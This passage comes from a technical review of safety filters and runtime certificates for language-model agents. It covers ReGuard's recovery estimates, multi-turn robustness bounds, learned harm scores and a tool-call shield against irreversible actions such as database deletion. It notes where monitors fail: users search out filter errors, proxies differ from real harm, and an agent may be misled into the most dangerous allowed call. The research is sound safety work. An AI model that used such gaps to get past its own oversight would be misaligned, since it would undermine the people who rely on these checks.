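| Trained with direct access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, using text descriptions | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

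ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, flagging only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy failed. Its value function also averages over possible next observations, so it does not provide the worst-case guarantee of a robust safe set.

In a third test, the filter could only advise a driver, played by another language model. The driver was a reactive variable that the filter could influence but not control. Advice raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver followed only advice that seemed urgent. The filter received the correct manoeuvre in advance, so this test measured how well it worded the advice. The filter intervened at more than 60% of steps, and a real driver might start to ignore such frequent warnings.

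Pandya and colleagues note that the method needs a simulator that reliably reports outcomes, which many tasks for language-model agents lack. Detecting unsafe actions may achieve little without a recovery policy. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) finds that checkers often identify unsafe tool use correctly, but agents struggle to continue after a rejection. In one airline test, an agent recovered safely after only 38.9% of interventions.

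### No agreed limit on what users may write

A robot's designer can assume a maximum running speed for pedestrians because human bodies have physical limits, but there is no comparable limit on what a user's next message to a language model might mean. If the designer plans for every possible text, the worst case is hard to calculate, and a strict filter may block almost everything. A guarantee based only on recorded attacks does not cover new ones.

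*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem manageable by allowing only small changes to the characters of a reference message. Its formal guarantee doesn't cover a user who rephrases the request. Even with this restriction, a guaranteed safety probability of 95% per turn gives a lower bound of only about 60% over ten turns and 8% over fifty.

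They propose a bound of βⁿ over n turns based on "safety persistence", where β is the guaranteed probability that the conversation stays safe and keeps a set share of its safety margin for another turn. They say this improves on pⁿ when β is greater than p, the worst-case probability of staying safe for one turn. But β cannot exceed the true value of p, because it requires the conversation to keep that share of its margin as well as stay safe. The bound can therefore improve only on an estimate of p that was too low.

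The harm score is another weakness because it usually depends on a learned judgement, whereas a robot can measure its distance from a wall. In *Safe RLHF*, the cost model classified 95.62% of test answers correctly in the first round and 84.54% in the second, after researchers added prompts designed to expose weaknesses. Crowdworkers agreed with each other about safety only 66.53% of the time. A proof that C stays below zero applies to this score, which may differ from actual harm.

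Users also change their behaviour when a defence changes. If a filter stops last month's attacks, users can look for other messages it misjudges, so a low attack success rate on a fixed test may not last in actual use. Pedestrians similarly react to a new safety margin, but some users actively search for errors.

### A guarantee for tool calls

A system that limits the agent's actions doesn't need to restrict what users write. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies this idea to irreversible actions such as deleting a database. It describes the state with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. A shield lists the types of tool call allowed in each state, always including one that stops and hands control to a person.

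The tool's response is uncontrolled, and its probabilities are unknown. Baheri and Wei estimate them from past logs and keep every set of probabilities that the data cannot rule out. Let V_n(s) be an upper bound on the probability of harm within the next n calls:

V_n(s) = max over allowed calls a, and over possible probabilities P, of E_P[ V_{n−1}(s′) ]

Both choices are pessimistic. The calculation assumes that the language model always makes the most dangerous allowed call, so the guarantee still applies if a malicious message misleads the model or the designer replaces it. If V is too high at the start, the designer removes calls from the list until V is within the chosen limit.

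The method needs large logs. Suppose a call has two possible results, one of them harmful, and there are 50 combinations of state and call. If none of 1,000 logged calls caused harm, the method's formula still puts the upper limit on that call's probability of harm at 6.2%, with 95% confidence across all combinations. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 38,000 calls. The formula is cautious, since an exact calculation for zero harmful results would give a limit of about 0.7% from the original 1,000 calls.

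This guarantee depends on several assumptions. The designer must list every possible result of each call, and the recorded facts must include everything that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei allow for small errors in the second assumption, but these errors loosen the limit on harm. If the conversation's history can shift the probabilities by a total of 0.01 at each step, the limit over a 20-call task rises by up to ten percentage points. The guarantee also assumes that stopping is always safe, which is false for a moving car.

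In a test file system, seven controllers, six of them based on language models, caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. That result is consistent with a true rate of unsafe outcomes of up to about 0.3% if the episodes were independent and equally risky. The shield also protected against a hazard absent from the logs, while a simpler method that relied on the logged frequencies certified the system as safe and then failed. Harmful text is harder to cover, because someone would first have to decide which answers count as harmful and record that judgement reliably in the state.
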